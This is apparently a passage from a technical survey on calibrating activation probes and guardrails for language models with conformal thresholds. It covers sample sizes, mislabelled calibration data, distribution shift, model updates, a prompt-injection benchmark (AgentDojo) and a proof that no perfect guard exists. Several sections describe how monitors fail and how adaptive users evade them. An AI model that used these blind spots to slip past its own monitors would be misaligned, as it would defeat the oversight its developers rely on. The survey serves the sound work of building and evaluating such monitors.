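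The false-alarm guarantee would hold even if the scores were random numbers. A monitor with random scores and a 5% false-alarm target would detect about 5% of violations.

### A threshold for a single calibration set

The guaranteed 5% is an average over possible calibration sets, and a small set can produce a threshold that is much too high or too low. In *ConformalGuard*, Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) measured this variation for an email filter with a 1% target. The false-alarm rate averaged 0.6% for every size of calibration set, but its standard deviation was 0.6 percentage points with 100 legitimate emails and 0.2 with 1,000. They recommend using at least 1,000.

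Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, uses the stricter, nested guarantee: with 95% confidence over the calibration set, the false-alarm rate is at most α. A short calculation gives the smallest calibration set that can support it:

1. The most cautious threshold the data can offer is the highest of the m harmless scores.
2. Its false-alarm rate exceeds α only if none of the m calibration conversations comes from the highest-scoring fraction α of all harmless conversations.
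3. If the conversations are independent, the probability of this is (1 − α)ᵐ.
4. Requiring that probability to be at most δ gives m ≥ log δ / log(1 − α).

For 95% confidence, δ is 0.05. The average guarantee needs fewer cases, because its formula only requires k to be no larger than n.

| Target false-alarm rate | Harmless cases needed, average guarantee | Harmless cases needed, 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
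| 10% | 9 | 29 |
| 5% | 19 | 59 |
| 1% | 99 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 2,995 |

Rare misuse calls for the lower rows, because otherwise false alarms far outnumber real ones.

Gao's monitor abstains when there are too few cases for any threshold to qualify. If there are more cases than the minimum, the developer can choose a lower threshold and detect more violations. For 100 cases and a 5% target, the second-highest score qualifies as a threshold because the chance that its false-alarm rate exceeds 5% is 3.7%. The third-highest score does not qualify because that chance rises to 11.8%. Under the average guarantee, the developer could use the fifth-highest score.

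Step 3 multiplies probabilities, so the cases must be independent, and Gao points out that exchangeability alone is not enough. Variations on one template are not independent, so 59 of them do not count as 59 cases.

### Scores with few distinct values

A conformal threshold can be very cautious if many conversations have the same score. Bista and colleagues compared three email filters with a 1% false-alarm target. BERT, which they trained for the task, produced 1,176 different scores. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o, which they only asked for a probability, produced 11 and 10. The ordinary, non-conformal thresholds come from a separate set of labelled emails, with no allowance for chance.

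| Filter | Detection, ordinary threshold | False alarms, ordinary threshold | Detection, conformal | False alarms, conformal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 99.6% | 0.8% | 99.5% | 0.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 93.8% | 4.0% | 87.5% | 0.8% |
| GPT-4o | 88.7% | 1.5% | 56.4% | 0.1% |

No threshold on GPT-4o's scores gave a false-alarm rate just under 1%, so the conformal method had to use one that gave 0.1%. Averaging three runs with some randomness produced 105 different scores and raised detection to 73.2%, with 0.5% false alarms. Breaking ties at random raised detection to 80.0%, but about 17% of the decisions then depended on a random number, which would be hard to justify to an auditor.

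A true-or-false rule has only two scores. GAVEL's rules raised false alarms on 8.8% of the UltraChat conversations, so if a developer calibrated on those verdicts with a 5% target, the monitor would never raise an alarm. The robustness value has many more levels, which leaves room for a threshold between no alarms and an 8.8% false alarm rate.

### Conformal monitoring of temporal logic

Researchers in runtime verification have mostly used conformal prediction for a different purpose. *Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification* (2022) applies it to monitors for signal temporal logic (STL). In *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (2025), the monitor predicts how a system will move and calculates a robustness value ρ̂ from the prediction. For each calibration run, the developer waits for the actual movement, calculates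 the true value ρ, and records the gap

R = ρ̂ − ρ.

A high quantile of these gaps gives a constant C such that, with high probability, the true robustness of a new run is at least ρ̂ − C. If C is 0.2, a predicted robustness of 0.31 gives a lower bound of 0.11. Like the earlier *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift* (2023), the method can also allow for differences between calibration runs and new ones.

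The true value of ρ is easy to get for a vehicle, because its position becomes known once it has moved. But someone has to label a conversation to determine whether a language model made a threat in it.

*Neural Predictive Monitoring under Partial Observability* (Cairoli, Bortolussi and Paoletti, 2021) studied monitors that receive only noisy, incomplete readings. One design predicted danger directly from the readings, while the other first estimated the system's true states, then predicted danger from those. Accuracy was above 99% for most of the six simulated systems, and estimating the states first tended to work better. But the simulator supplied the true states for training. For a language model, the direct design needs one label per conversation, while the other needs a label for every concept on every segment.

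Some methods avoid true robustness values. *Conformal Prediction for Signal Temporal Logic Inference* (2025), which is about learning STL rules from data, builds its conformal score from the computed values. For rules over activations, true values would add little. If the true robustness is 0.5 for a violation and −0.5 for a harmless conversation, the gap R is the computed score plus 0.5 for a harmless conversation and is never above 0 for a violation. Bounding the largest gaps therefore amounts to setting a threshold on the scores of harmless conversations, as before.

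A monitor can also meet a bound on errors over all conversations while failing to detect violations. If 1% of conversations are violations, a monitor that never raises an alarm is right 99% of the time. *Learning-Based Approaches to Predictive Monitoring with Conformal Statistical Guarantees* (Cairoli, Bortolussi and Paoletti, 2023) describes label-conditional conformal prediction, which bounds the error rate separately for each class. Calibrating only on harmless conversations is the half of this method that bounds false alarms.

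### Four tests of activation monitors

Gao applied the 95%-confidence threshold to activation monitors in four settings. In Models Under Pressure, the monitor detected whether a prompt was high-stakes. In LASR, it predicted whether a model was about to refuse a request. In AgentDojo, it predicted whether an agent would carry out a planted instruction that the agent had just read in a tool result. In ST-WebAgentBench, it predicted whether a web agent would fail at its task.

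The monitors for the first two settings use both activations and text features, and the others in the table use only activations. A calibration case is a case without the property that the monitor is meant to detect.

| Setting | Calibration cases | AUC | Detection, 5% target | False alarms, 5% target | Detection, 10% target | False alarms, 10% target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models Under Pressure | 69 | 0.957 | 64.2% | 0.7% | 74.2% | 2.3% |
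| LASR | 372 | 0.935 | 71.9% | 2.4% | 78.2% | 9.1% |
| AgentDojo, last token | 100 | 0.803 | 5.3% | 0% | 52.6% | 18.7% |
| AgentDojo, average over tokens | 100 | 0.922 | 0% | 0% | 10.5% | 0% |
| ST-WebAgentBench | 23 | 0.874 | abstained | abstained | abstained | abstained |

In the first two settings, activations clearly helped. Text-only monitors detected 37.8% and 61.3% at the 5% target. But Gao had required a detection rate of at least 80% at both targets, and no monitor reached it.

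The AgentDojo monitor with an AUC of 0.922 detected none of the 38 unsafe cases at the 5% target. AUC summarizes performance across all thresholds, but a low false-alarm target makes the threshold depend on only the highest harmless scores. Suppose two of 100 harmless cases score higher than every unsafe case, and the other 98 score lower. The AUC is 0.98, but the monitor detects no unsafe cases because the 5% threshold is the second-highest harmless score.

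The AUC is also measured per attempt, while the detection rate is measured per case, with ten attempts at the same task in each case. A case counted as a false alarm if any of its safe attempts raised an alarm, and as detected if any of its unsafe attempts did. Scoring by case suits a system that retries tasks but not an agent that tries once, and Gao found that the results changed a lot with the number of attempts.

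At the 10% target, the last-token monitor raised 14 false alarms in 75 cases, a rate of 18.7%. If the calibration and test cases had come from the same distribution, the chance of 14 or more false alarms would have been 0.17%. Both sets came from the same benchmark and used the same agent, but they contained different user tasks, which may have broken the guarantee. AgentDojo also had slightly fewer unsafe test cases than the 40 Gao had required in advance, so Gao labels the test "support-insufficient".

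ST-WebAgentBench had 23 calibration cases, fewer than the 29 needed for a 10% target or the 59 needed for 5%. The monitor therefore raised no alarms, and Gao reports this as an abstention instead of a false-alarm rate of zero.

Training a probe for the low-false-alarm range may help. On LASR, one such probe had a lower AUC than the original (0.918 against 0.934), but at the 10% target it had a higher detection rate (81.1% against 77.8%) and fewer false alarms. However, Gao had already seen the test results before trying this probe, and a similar probe for the 5% target did worse than the original.

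### Why misses are harder to bound

The same calculation can bound the miss rate if the developer replaces the harmless cases with violations. If a monitor catches all of 100 independent test violations, its miss rate is below 3% with 95% confidence, because a monitor that misses 3% would catch all 100 less than 5% of the time (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 4.8%). GAVEL caught all 100 test conversations in each of two of its nine categories. Its true miss rate in those categories could still be almost 3%, even for conversations that GPT-4.1 writes in the same way.

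Violations are much harder to collect than harmless conversations. If one conversation in 10,000 is a violation, developers would have to randomly sample about 3 million conversations to get the 299 violations needed to show a miss rate below 1%. They can write violations themselves or ask a language model to, but the bound then covers only violations of that kind, and real attackers can choose their methods after the test.

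A threshold that limits false alarms may miss too many violations, so a developer has to check both errors at the same threshold. The Learn-then-Test method tests each candidate threshold and accepts it only if the calibration data rule out both a false-alarm rate above its limit and a detection rate below its minimum. It makes the tests stricter to account for the number of thresholds it tries.

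Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing*, used Learn-then-Test for robots. Their probe reads the internal activations of a model that turns camera images and instructions into movements, and it tries to raise an alarm before the robot fails. They calibrated the highest score in each episode. With a confidence of 90%, the method gave these results over 14 runs:

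| False-alarm limit | Guaranteed early detection | Runs with an accepted threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | none | 0 |
| 15% | 15% | 7 |
| 20% | 35% | 7 |
| 30% | 45% | 7 |
| 50% | 65% | 10 |

Both guarantees held on new episodes of familiar tasks in every accepted run. The guarantees were weak partly because each calibration set contained only 66 to 90 successful episodes. After the correction for trying many thresholds, a threshold could meet the 10% limit only if it gave no false alarms on 66 successes, or at most one on 90.

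Ordinary conformal thresholds kept false alarms within the limit in only 57–71% of runs. Podolinsky and colleagues warn that such thresholds can give a false sense of safety. But the guarantee covers only the average false-alarm rate across runs, and the averages were at or close to the limits (9.3% for a limit of 10%, for example).

The two guaranteed rates also give a minimum for the share of alarms that are real. With a 20% false-alarm limit and 35% detection, that minimum was about 71%, because more than half of the robots' episodes ended in failure. If only one conversation in 1,000 were a violation, the same rates would guarantee only that 0.17% of alarms were real.

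### Wrong labels

Calibration assumes that the labels are right, but developers increasingly get them from language models. Schirmer and colleagues used o3-mini to label maths solutions by comparing each final answer with the known one. Podolinsky and colleagues used Gemini to label when each robot failed in a video, so their guarantee of early detection is relative to Gemini's labels. Deciding whether a conversation is manipulative is harder than checking a maths answer, so more of those labels are likely to be wrong.

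If a judge labels some violations as harmless, those violations' high scores enter the calibration set and raise the threshold. The false-alarm guarantee still holds, but the monitor misses more violations.

The opposite mistake, labeling harmless conversations as violations, can break the guarantee. Suppose a judge wrongly labels the 30 highest-scoring of 1,000 harmless conversations as violations. The developer calibrates on the remaining 970 with a target of α = 5%, which puts the threshold at the 48th-highest score. The 30 excluded conversations all scored higher, so the real false-alarm rate is about 78 in 1,000, or 7.8%. Bista and colleagues give a general limit of α + ε on the false-alarm rate, where ε is the total variation distance between the calibration distribution and the real one (the largest difference in the probability they give to any event). Here ε is 3%, so the limit is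 8%.

The same problem arises without a judge if a developer calibrates on conversations that an earlier filter passed as safe. These are likely to have low scores, so the new threshold will be too low. Bista and colleagues warn about this selection effect when the calibration data are emails that a system or an analyst has confirmed as legitimate.

Wrong labels can also hide misses. Suppose a probe misses 20 of 100 violations, and the judge labels 15 of those 20 as harmless because the same disguise works on both. The labelled set then contains 85 violations, of which the probe misses five. Its miss rate appears to be about 6% instead of 20%, and a larger sample with the same judge wouldn't correct this. A developer can estimate this error by having people label a random sample that includes conversations the judge labelled harmless.

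### Averages that hide bad groups

In Gao's AgentDojo test, a text-only monitor with a 5% target raised false alarms on 2.67% of harmless cases. Both false alarms were on tasks in the messaging app Slack, where the rate was 14.29%. With so few alarms, the Slack rate is very uncertain, but a guarantee on the overall rate would allow such a difference even with plenty of data.

A developer can calibrate each group separately, but this requires more labels. With ten groups and a 5% target, each group needs at least 59 harmless cases. To be 95% confident that all ten thresholds are good, the developer can allow each one a 0.5% chance of being bad. This raises the minimum to 104 cases per group, or 1,040 in total. The developer also has to choose the groups in advance and may overlook one that is badly affected.

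### Evidence over many conversations

A guarantee for one conversation is not enough for an operator to judge whether a series of alarms is due to chance. If harmless conversations raise alarms 5% of the time, 12 alarms in 100 conversations look suspicious, but an operator who checks every day will eventually see that many by chance.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SCOPE*, address this for services that should reject requests outside their purpose, such as a shop assistant asked for medical advice. A linear probe on one hidden layer scores each request, and a conformal threshold decides which ones to reject. The system then keeps a running total of the evidence, called an e-process. The total starts at 1, and each request multiplies it by

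p₁/ε if the probe rejects the request, or (1 − p₁)/(1 − ε) if it accepts it.

Here ε is the highest rejection rate expected for ordinary requests, and p₁ is a higher rate that the operator chooses in advance. With ε = 5% and p₁ = 20%, a rejection multiplies the evidence by 4 and an acceptance multiplies it by 0.84. If the true rejection rate is 5%, the average factor is 0.05 × 4 + 0.95 × 0.84 ≈ 1, so the evidence does not tend to grow. By Ville's inequality, the chance that it ever reaches 20 is then at most 1 in 20, however often the operator looks. If the true rate is 20%, the evidence typically reaches 20 after about 21 requests.

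SCOPE worked well when the unwanted requests were very different from ordinary ones. In one comparison, the linear probe rejected 94% of banking requests sent to a travel service, and the evidence reached its limit in every test stream. When the task was to separate closely related banking requests, the probe rejected only 4% of the unwanted ones, and the evidence reached its limit in 1% of streams, compared with 2% for streams of ordinary requests.

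Reaching the limit shows only that the probe rejects requests unusually often, not that the stream contains a violation. In another test, Li and colleagues reworded legitimate banking requests without changing their meaning, and the evidence reached the limit in 40% of streams. A language model's operator would have reason to investigate if the evidence reached the limit.

Schirmer and colleagues tested monitors that accumulate evidence in a similar way within a single output. These monitors caught more wrong maths solutions than a fixed threshold did, but they raised the alarm much later. The fixed threshold typically raised it about halfway through. One version of the accumulating monitors also exceeded its false-alarm targets of 5% and 10% on solutions by Mistral-7B.

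Li and colleagues' guarantee also depends on ε. They take it from an ordinary conformal threshold, which limits the rejection rate only on average over calibration sets. If their set was unlucky and the probe really rejects 8% of ordinary requests, the limit of 1 in 20 no longer applies. An operator can fix this by using the 95%-confidence threshold instead. The chance of a false conclusion is then at most 10%, with 5% for a bad threshold and 5% for the evidence.

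## Which guarantees survive new inputs, model updates and evasion?

A calibrated threshold depends on the conversations in the calibration set and on the model that processed them. Once a monitor is in use, people make new kinds of requests, developers update the model, and some users change how they write in response to the monitor. Any of these changes can break the exchangeability that conformal guarantees assume.

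### What a shift in the inputs can cost

The limit of α + ε for mislabelled calibration data also applies when traffic changes. If the distribution of harmless conversations in deployment is within total variation distance ε of the one used for calibration, a false-alarm rate of α can rise to at most α + ε. Likewise, if the distribution of violations shifts by at most ε, a detection rate of d cannot fall below d − ε.

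Suppose a monitor raises false alarms on 5% of harmless conversations, and then 10% of the harmless traffic becomes a new kind of request, such as help with legal forms. The other 90% still contributes 4.5 percentage points of false alarms, and the new requests add between 0 and 10 points. The overall rate is therefore between 4.5% and 14.5%, so the general bound of 15% is only half a point above the worst case. But such a bound is of little use for rare misuse. After the same shift, a monitor calibrated to 1% could reach a false alarm rate of about 11%. If one conversation in 1,000 were a violation, only about one alarm in 110 would be real, even with perfect detection.

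The bound is usually vacuous if ε measures the distance between whole conversations. UltraChat and DialogueSum, the two collections of ordinary conversations used to test GAVEL, are so easy to tell apart that ε would be close to 100%. The bound also holds if ε measures the distance between the monitor's scores, which is never larger because computing a score cannot add information. But Rozenfeld and colleagues measured false-alarm rates on the two collections that differ by about 8 percentage points, so the distance between scores is at least that large.

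An operator can estimate ε from samples of old and new traffic, but only for traffic that has already arrived. If a kind of request makes up 0.1% of conversations, a sample of 1,000 has a 37% chance of containing none of it, and that kind of request could make up 20% next month. Any value of ε for future inputs is therefore an assumption about how people will use the model. Gao lists "transport to deployment" as a separate requirement for a certified threshold, and failure to meet it may explain why the AgentDojo thresholds exceeded their 10% target.

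### A threshold with a shift budget

Robust conformal prediction sets its threshold to allow for distribution shift up to an assumed limit. *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift* applies it to monitors that predict whether a robot or aircraft will satisfy a temporal rule. The developer chooses the limit, ε, and the guarantee covers every deployment distribution within that distance of the calibration distribution.

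The method works with a family of distance measures called f-divergences. For total variation, its formulas simplify to a small change in the usual recipe. With n calibration scores sorted from lowest to highest, the threshold is the score in position

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α + ε)⌉.

In effect, the developer calibrates for a false-alarm rate of α − ε and keeps the rest of α in reserve for the shift. For a 5% target, the budget has these effects:

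| Budget ε | Rate to calibrate for | Harmless cases needed | Threshold with 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 19 | 50th-highest score |
| 2% | 3% | 33 | 30th-highest score |
| 4% | 1% | 99 | 10th-highest score |
| 4.9% | 0.1% | 999 | highest score |
| 5% or more | none | no number is enough | infinite |

Once ε reaches α, the position k exceeds the number of scores, so the only valid threshold is infinite and the monitor never raises an alarm. To cover a shift like the one between GAVEL's two collections, a developer would have to accept a target α above 8%.

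The first experiment used a simulated F-16 that had to stay at a height of at least 60 feet. The noise in the height signal had a standard deviation of 3 feet in calibration and 3.5 feet in deployment, a shift the researchers estimated at 14.2%. They wanted a lower bound on the rule's robustness value that would be correct at least 80% of the time. With 2,000 calibration runs, allowing for this shift moves the threshold from the 1,601st score to the 1,885th. The adjusted bound met the 80% target, but the ordinary one did not.

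In the second experiment, a robot arm had to carry a box past a human inspector at a moderate speed. Between calibration and deployment, the range of starting positions moved by one centimetre in each of two directions. This produced a total variation distance of almost 10% between the starting positions, and the researchers estimated shifts of 5.1% and 7.6% for the monitor's scores. They could tolerate these shifts because they allowed a 20% failure rate. With a 5% target, either shift would have made the threshold infinite.

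The researchers also developed a version that bounds every predicate at every time step, so an operator can see which part of a rule is at risk. An earlier method divided the allowed failure rate equally among the predicted steps, which would have limited ε to 1.5% for the robot's 13 steps. The new version rescales the errors and calibrates only the largest in each run, so ε can again be anything below α. A developer of activation rules could treat features and tokens in the same way.

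To estimate ε for the robot, the researchers compared 800 calibration runs with 800 deployment runs. Anyone with 800 deployment runs could calibrate on them directly and would need no budget. The researchers made the estimate only to validate their method, and in practice they treat ε as a setting that makes the monitor more cautious.

*Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* extends the same method to groups of agents and to rules about how the agents are connected. The threshold becomes infinite at the same point. In the drone simulation, the reference speed changes only from 6 to 5.9 between calibration and deployment. The paper also describes a hostile drone that deliberately departs from the swarm's normal behaviour. The guarantee covers such a drone only if the resulting shift stays within the budget, which nobody can know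 in advance.

### Probes on unfamiliar tasks

Calibration moves a threshold but doesn't change how a probe ranks cases, and that ranking can fail on a new task. In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes to predict whether a language model had answered a question correctly. They used seven datasets covering general knowledge, reading comprehension, biology and arithmetic.

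Probes trained on one dataset usually did much worse on the others. The cosine similarity between probe directions was mostly below 0.5, and probes with more similar directions transferred better (a correlation of 0.59). Calling the directions "orthogonal" overstates the difference a little, because a cosine of 0.5 is an angle of 60 degrees, while two random directions in the model's 3,584 dimensions would typically have a cosine of about 0.01. However, when the researchers restricted the probes to a few dimensions, most pairs shared less than 15% of them. A probe trained on six datasets at once did not match a specialised probe on the seventh, and neither did a more complex probe with 16 expert networks.

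The researchers then tried to limit how often a probe endorses a wrong answer on a dataset it has never seen. Their target was 30%.

| Method | Wrong answers endorsed, average | Wrong answers endorsed, 80th percentile | Correct answers endorsed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default threshold | 34% | 69% | 52% |
| Conformal | 25% | 47% | 56% |
| Multi-task conformal | 9% | 23% | 24% |

Ordinary conformal calibration met the target on average, but in the worst fifth of the tests the probe endorsed at least 47% of wrong answers. The multi-task method calibrates across whole tasks as well as questions. It kept the share of wrong answers endorsed below 30% in at least four fifths of the tests, but the probe then endorsed only about a quarter of the correct answers. A safety monitor with the same recall would miss about three quarters of violations.

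Even the multi-task result lacks a firm guarantee, because its tasks are not exchangeable. Six tasks are too few to calibrate on, so the researchers split them into subtasks of 1,000 questions, but two subtasks from the same dataset resemble each other more than either resembles a new task. Correctness may also be unusually hard to detect across tasks. GAVEL's probes, which detect narrower concepts, worked well in languages absent from their training sentences.

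### Model updates

A probe's weights are fixed, but the activations it reads change whenever the developer updates the model. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained linear probes on two open models, updated the models in twelve ways and retested the unchanged probes. Quantization, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to save memory, lowered AUC by at least 0.05 in only 1–3% of the tests. Fine-tuning, which trains the model further, lowered it by that much in 43–54% of the tests.

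Probes that detect personal information had large drops in AUC in 57% of tests, compared with 8% for probes related to refusals. New probes trained on the updated model typically recovered 98% of the lost AUC, so the information usually remained in the activations and the old probes were mostly using the wrong direction.

An update can also make a monitor worse without changing its AUC. If every score rises by the same amount, the ranking of prompts and the AUC stay the same, but more harmless prompts exceed the old threshold. For example, suppose harmless scores are normally distributed and the threshold allows 1% false alarms. Raising all the scores by 1.3 standard deviations increases the false-alarm rate to about 15%.

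Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, found a shift of almost exactly this size. They set thresholds for a 1% false-alarm rate per prompt, then replaced the model with a later public version. Here are four of their 18 tests:

| Update | Change in false-alarm rate | Detection, before and after | AUC, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
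| Mistral-7B v0.1, base to instruct | ×17 | 40%, 79% | 0.917, 0.911 |
| Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B | ×3.2 | 42%, 57% | 0.916, 0.916 |
| Tulu-3-8B, last training stage | ×0.9 | 83%, 81% | 0.987, 0.987 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.1 to v0.2 | ×0.06 | 74%, 37% | 0.978, 0.973 |

In the first row, the average false-alarm rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. The table's factor is slightly higher because it averages the ratio over many random splits of the data. After the last update, false alarms almost disappeared, but the monitor lost half of its detections. The false-alarm rate at least doubled in ten of the 18 tests and fell by more than half in one. Under Duan's criteria, which use AUC, none of the 18 probes would count as stale.

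A developer can find this damage without new labels by running stored harmless prompts through the updated model and counting how many score above the threshold. Across layers of the models, this check flagged 94% of the cases in which the false-alarm rate had doubled or halved, and cleared 89% of the rest. A rule based on AUC flagged 2% of the damaged cases.

The same prompts can be used to repair the threshold. When Shire and Kim reset it using 1,000 stored harmless prompts, the average false-alarm rate returned to between 0.98% and 1.02% in all nine tests, against a target of 1%. The detection rate did not always recover. For the first update in the table, it was 40% before the update and 35% after the repair, and with a second dataset it fell from 71% to 63%.

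These thresholds are estimates without a guarantee. A developer who wants 95% confidence that the false-positive rate is at most 1% would have to set the threshold at the fifth-highest of 1,000 scores instead of roughly the tenth-highest, and would detect fewer violations. The prompts would also have to be a random sample of harmless traffic.

Another repair, called realignment, runs unlabelled prompts through both versions of the model and fits a map from the new activations back to the old ones. It repaired all 111 of Duan's stale cases, though a case counted as repaired if it regained half of the lost AUC or reached 0.70. Shire and Kim found that realignment preserves the ranking but often leaves the threshold wrong. The false-alarm rate was off by a factor of more than 1.5 in all 27 tests with one kind of map, and in 13 with another. A developer who realigns a probe should therefore set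 its threshold again.

Probes can also be designed to be less sensitive to model updates. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) tests "anchored" probes, which use an activation's similarity to the activations of a set of reference texts. Ordinary probes on one model lost 8.1 points after that model was fine-tuned on only 256 examples. On a smaller model, anchored probes lost less than 5 points on average in every setting.

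A monitor like GAVEL reads activations while the model writes, and an updated model writes different replies. Replaying old conversations would therefore test the monitor on text that the new model might never produce. The developer has to generate new replies to the stored prompts and check that the resulting conversations are still harmless. An update can also shift each feature's scores by a different amount. Calibrating a single score for the whole rule corrects the false-alarm rate but does not repair a feature that has stopped responding to its concept.

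### Users and models that adapt

Exchangeability also fails when people respond to the monitor. The calibration conversations took place before the threshold existed, so nobody could have reacted to it, but later users may change how they write after a message is blocked.

Determined users can evade activation monitors. Rozenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that adversaries may adapt to GAVEL, though they expect this to be difficult because it would undermine the misuse. They leave the question to future research. GAVEL's detection rates on disguised misuse were measured against a few fixed strategies, so they do not bound how often someone who studies the monitor could evade it.

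Adaptation is a smaller problem for false alarms than for misses. Most people with harmless requests have no reason to avoid the monitor. Their traffic may still change, for instance if novelists whose crime scenes keep raising alarms move to another service, but an operator can recalibrate on recent harmless conversations. People who commit violations have a strong reason to adapt. Without a limit on how far they can adapt, ε for violations may be as high as 100%, so the guaranteed detection rate is zero. Recalibrating on recent violations helps less, because the ones the monitor misses are the least likely to be collected.

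Training a model to raise fewer alarms may also change its activations in ways that lower the monitor's scores without removing the violations. Labelled violations from the old model would then no longer represent those of the new one.

Guarantees that do not involve probability remain true, but they may no longer apply to the cases that matter. For example, a certificate that a probe detects every point in a fixed region of activations still holds after a model update, but the update may move the activations of harmful text out of that region.

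### Policies that no algorithm can enforce perfectly

*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) proves a limit on guards that better engineering cannot remove. The paper defines a policy as a set of forbidden outputs, and a guard as any algorithm that reads a prompt and an output, then blocks or allows the output. If a model can produce every finite string of text, a guard that makes no mistakes exists if and only if some algorithm can decide which strings are forbidden.

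One direction is immediate, since an algorithm that decides the policy is itself a perfect guard. For the other direction, suppose that a perfect guard exists. The following procedure then decides whether any given string is forbidden:

1. Try every combination of prompt and random choices in turn until the model produces the string. This search always ends, because every string is a possible output.
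2. Give that prompt and the string to the guard. Its verdict is the answer.

For some policies, no algorithm can correctly classify every output as permitted or forbidden. One example is a ban on programs that would ever perform a harmful action. An algorithm that could identify these programs could also solve the halting problem, which is to decide whether any given program eventually stops, and no algorithm can do this. Every guard for such a policy makes infinitely many mistakes, because if it made only finitely many, a developer could correct them all with a list of exceptions and have a perfect guard. A guard that blocks every forbidden output must therefore also block infinitely many permitted ones.

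This limit also applies to monitors that read activations. A model computes its activations from the prompt and the text so far, so an activation monitor is still an algorithm that works from the prompt and the output.

The theorem assumes that every string is a possible output. A model with a maximum output length has only finitely many outputs, so a perfect guard exists in principle as an enormous lookup table. Amer and colleagues show that no single algorithm can produce a correct guard for every length limit, but this doesn't rule out a perfect guard for a particular system. The theorem also requires an exactly defined policy, and the researchers point out that the word "deception" alone is not precise enough.

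The theorem also sets no minimum average error rate, because infinitely many outputs can have a tiny total probability. For any distribution of outputs, some finite list covers more than 99.9% of what the model writes. A guard could pass the permitted outputs on that list and block everything else. It would never let a forbidden output through, and the chance that it would block a permitted one would be below 0.1%. A monitor can therefore have very low measured error rates without contradicting the theorem.

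A low average error rate offers little protection against an adversary who seeks out the guard's mistakes. Amer and colleagues calculate a minimum expected loss per use by multiplying the share of uses that are adversarial, the adversary's chance of success and the smallest loss from a success. If one use in 10,000 is adversarial, half of those succeed and each success costs at least $1 million, the expected loss is at least $50 per use, however rarely the guard errs on ordinary outputs.

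Some rules about actions avoid the problem. If a monitor observes every action of a running program and can stop each one before it happens, it can perfectly enforce a ban on any specified set of actions. The bank's rule on large unauthorised payments can be enforced this way if the software can refuse a payment as well as log it.
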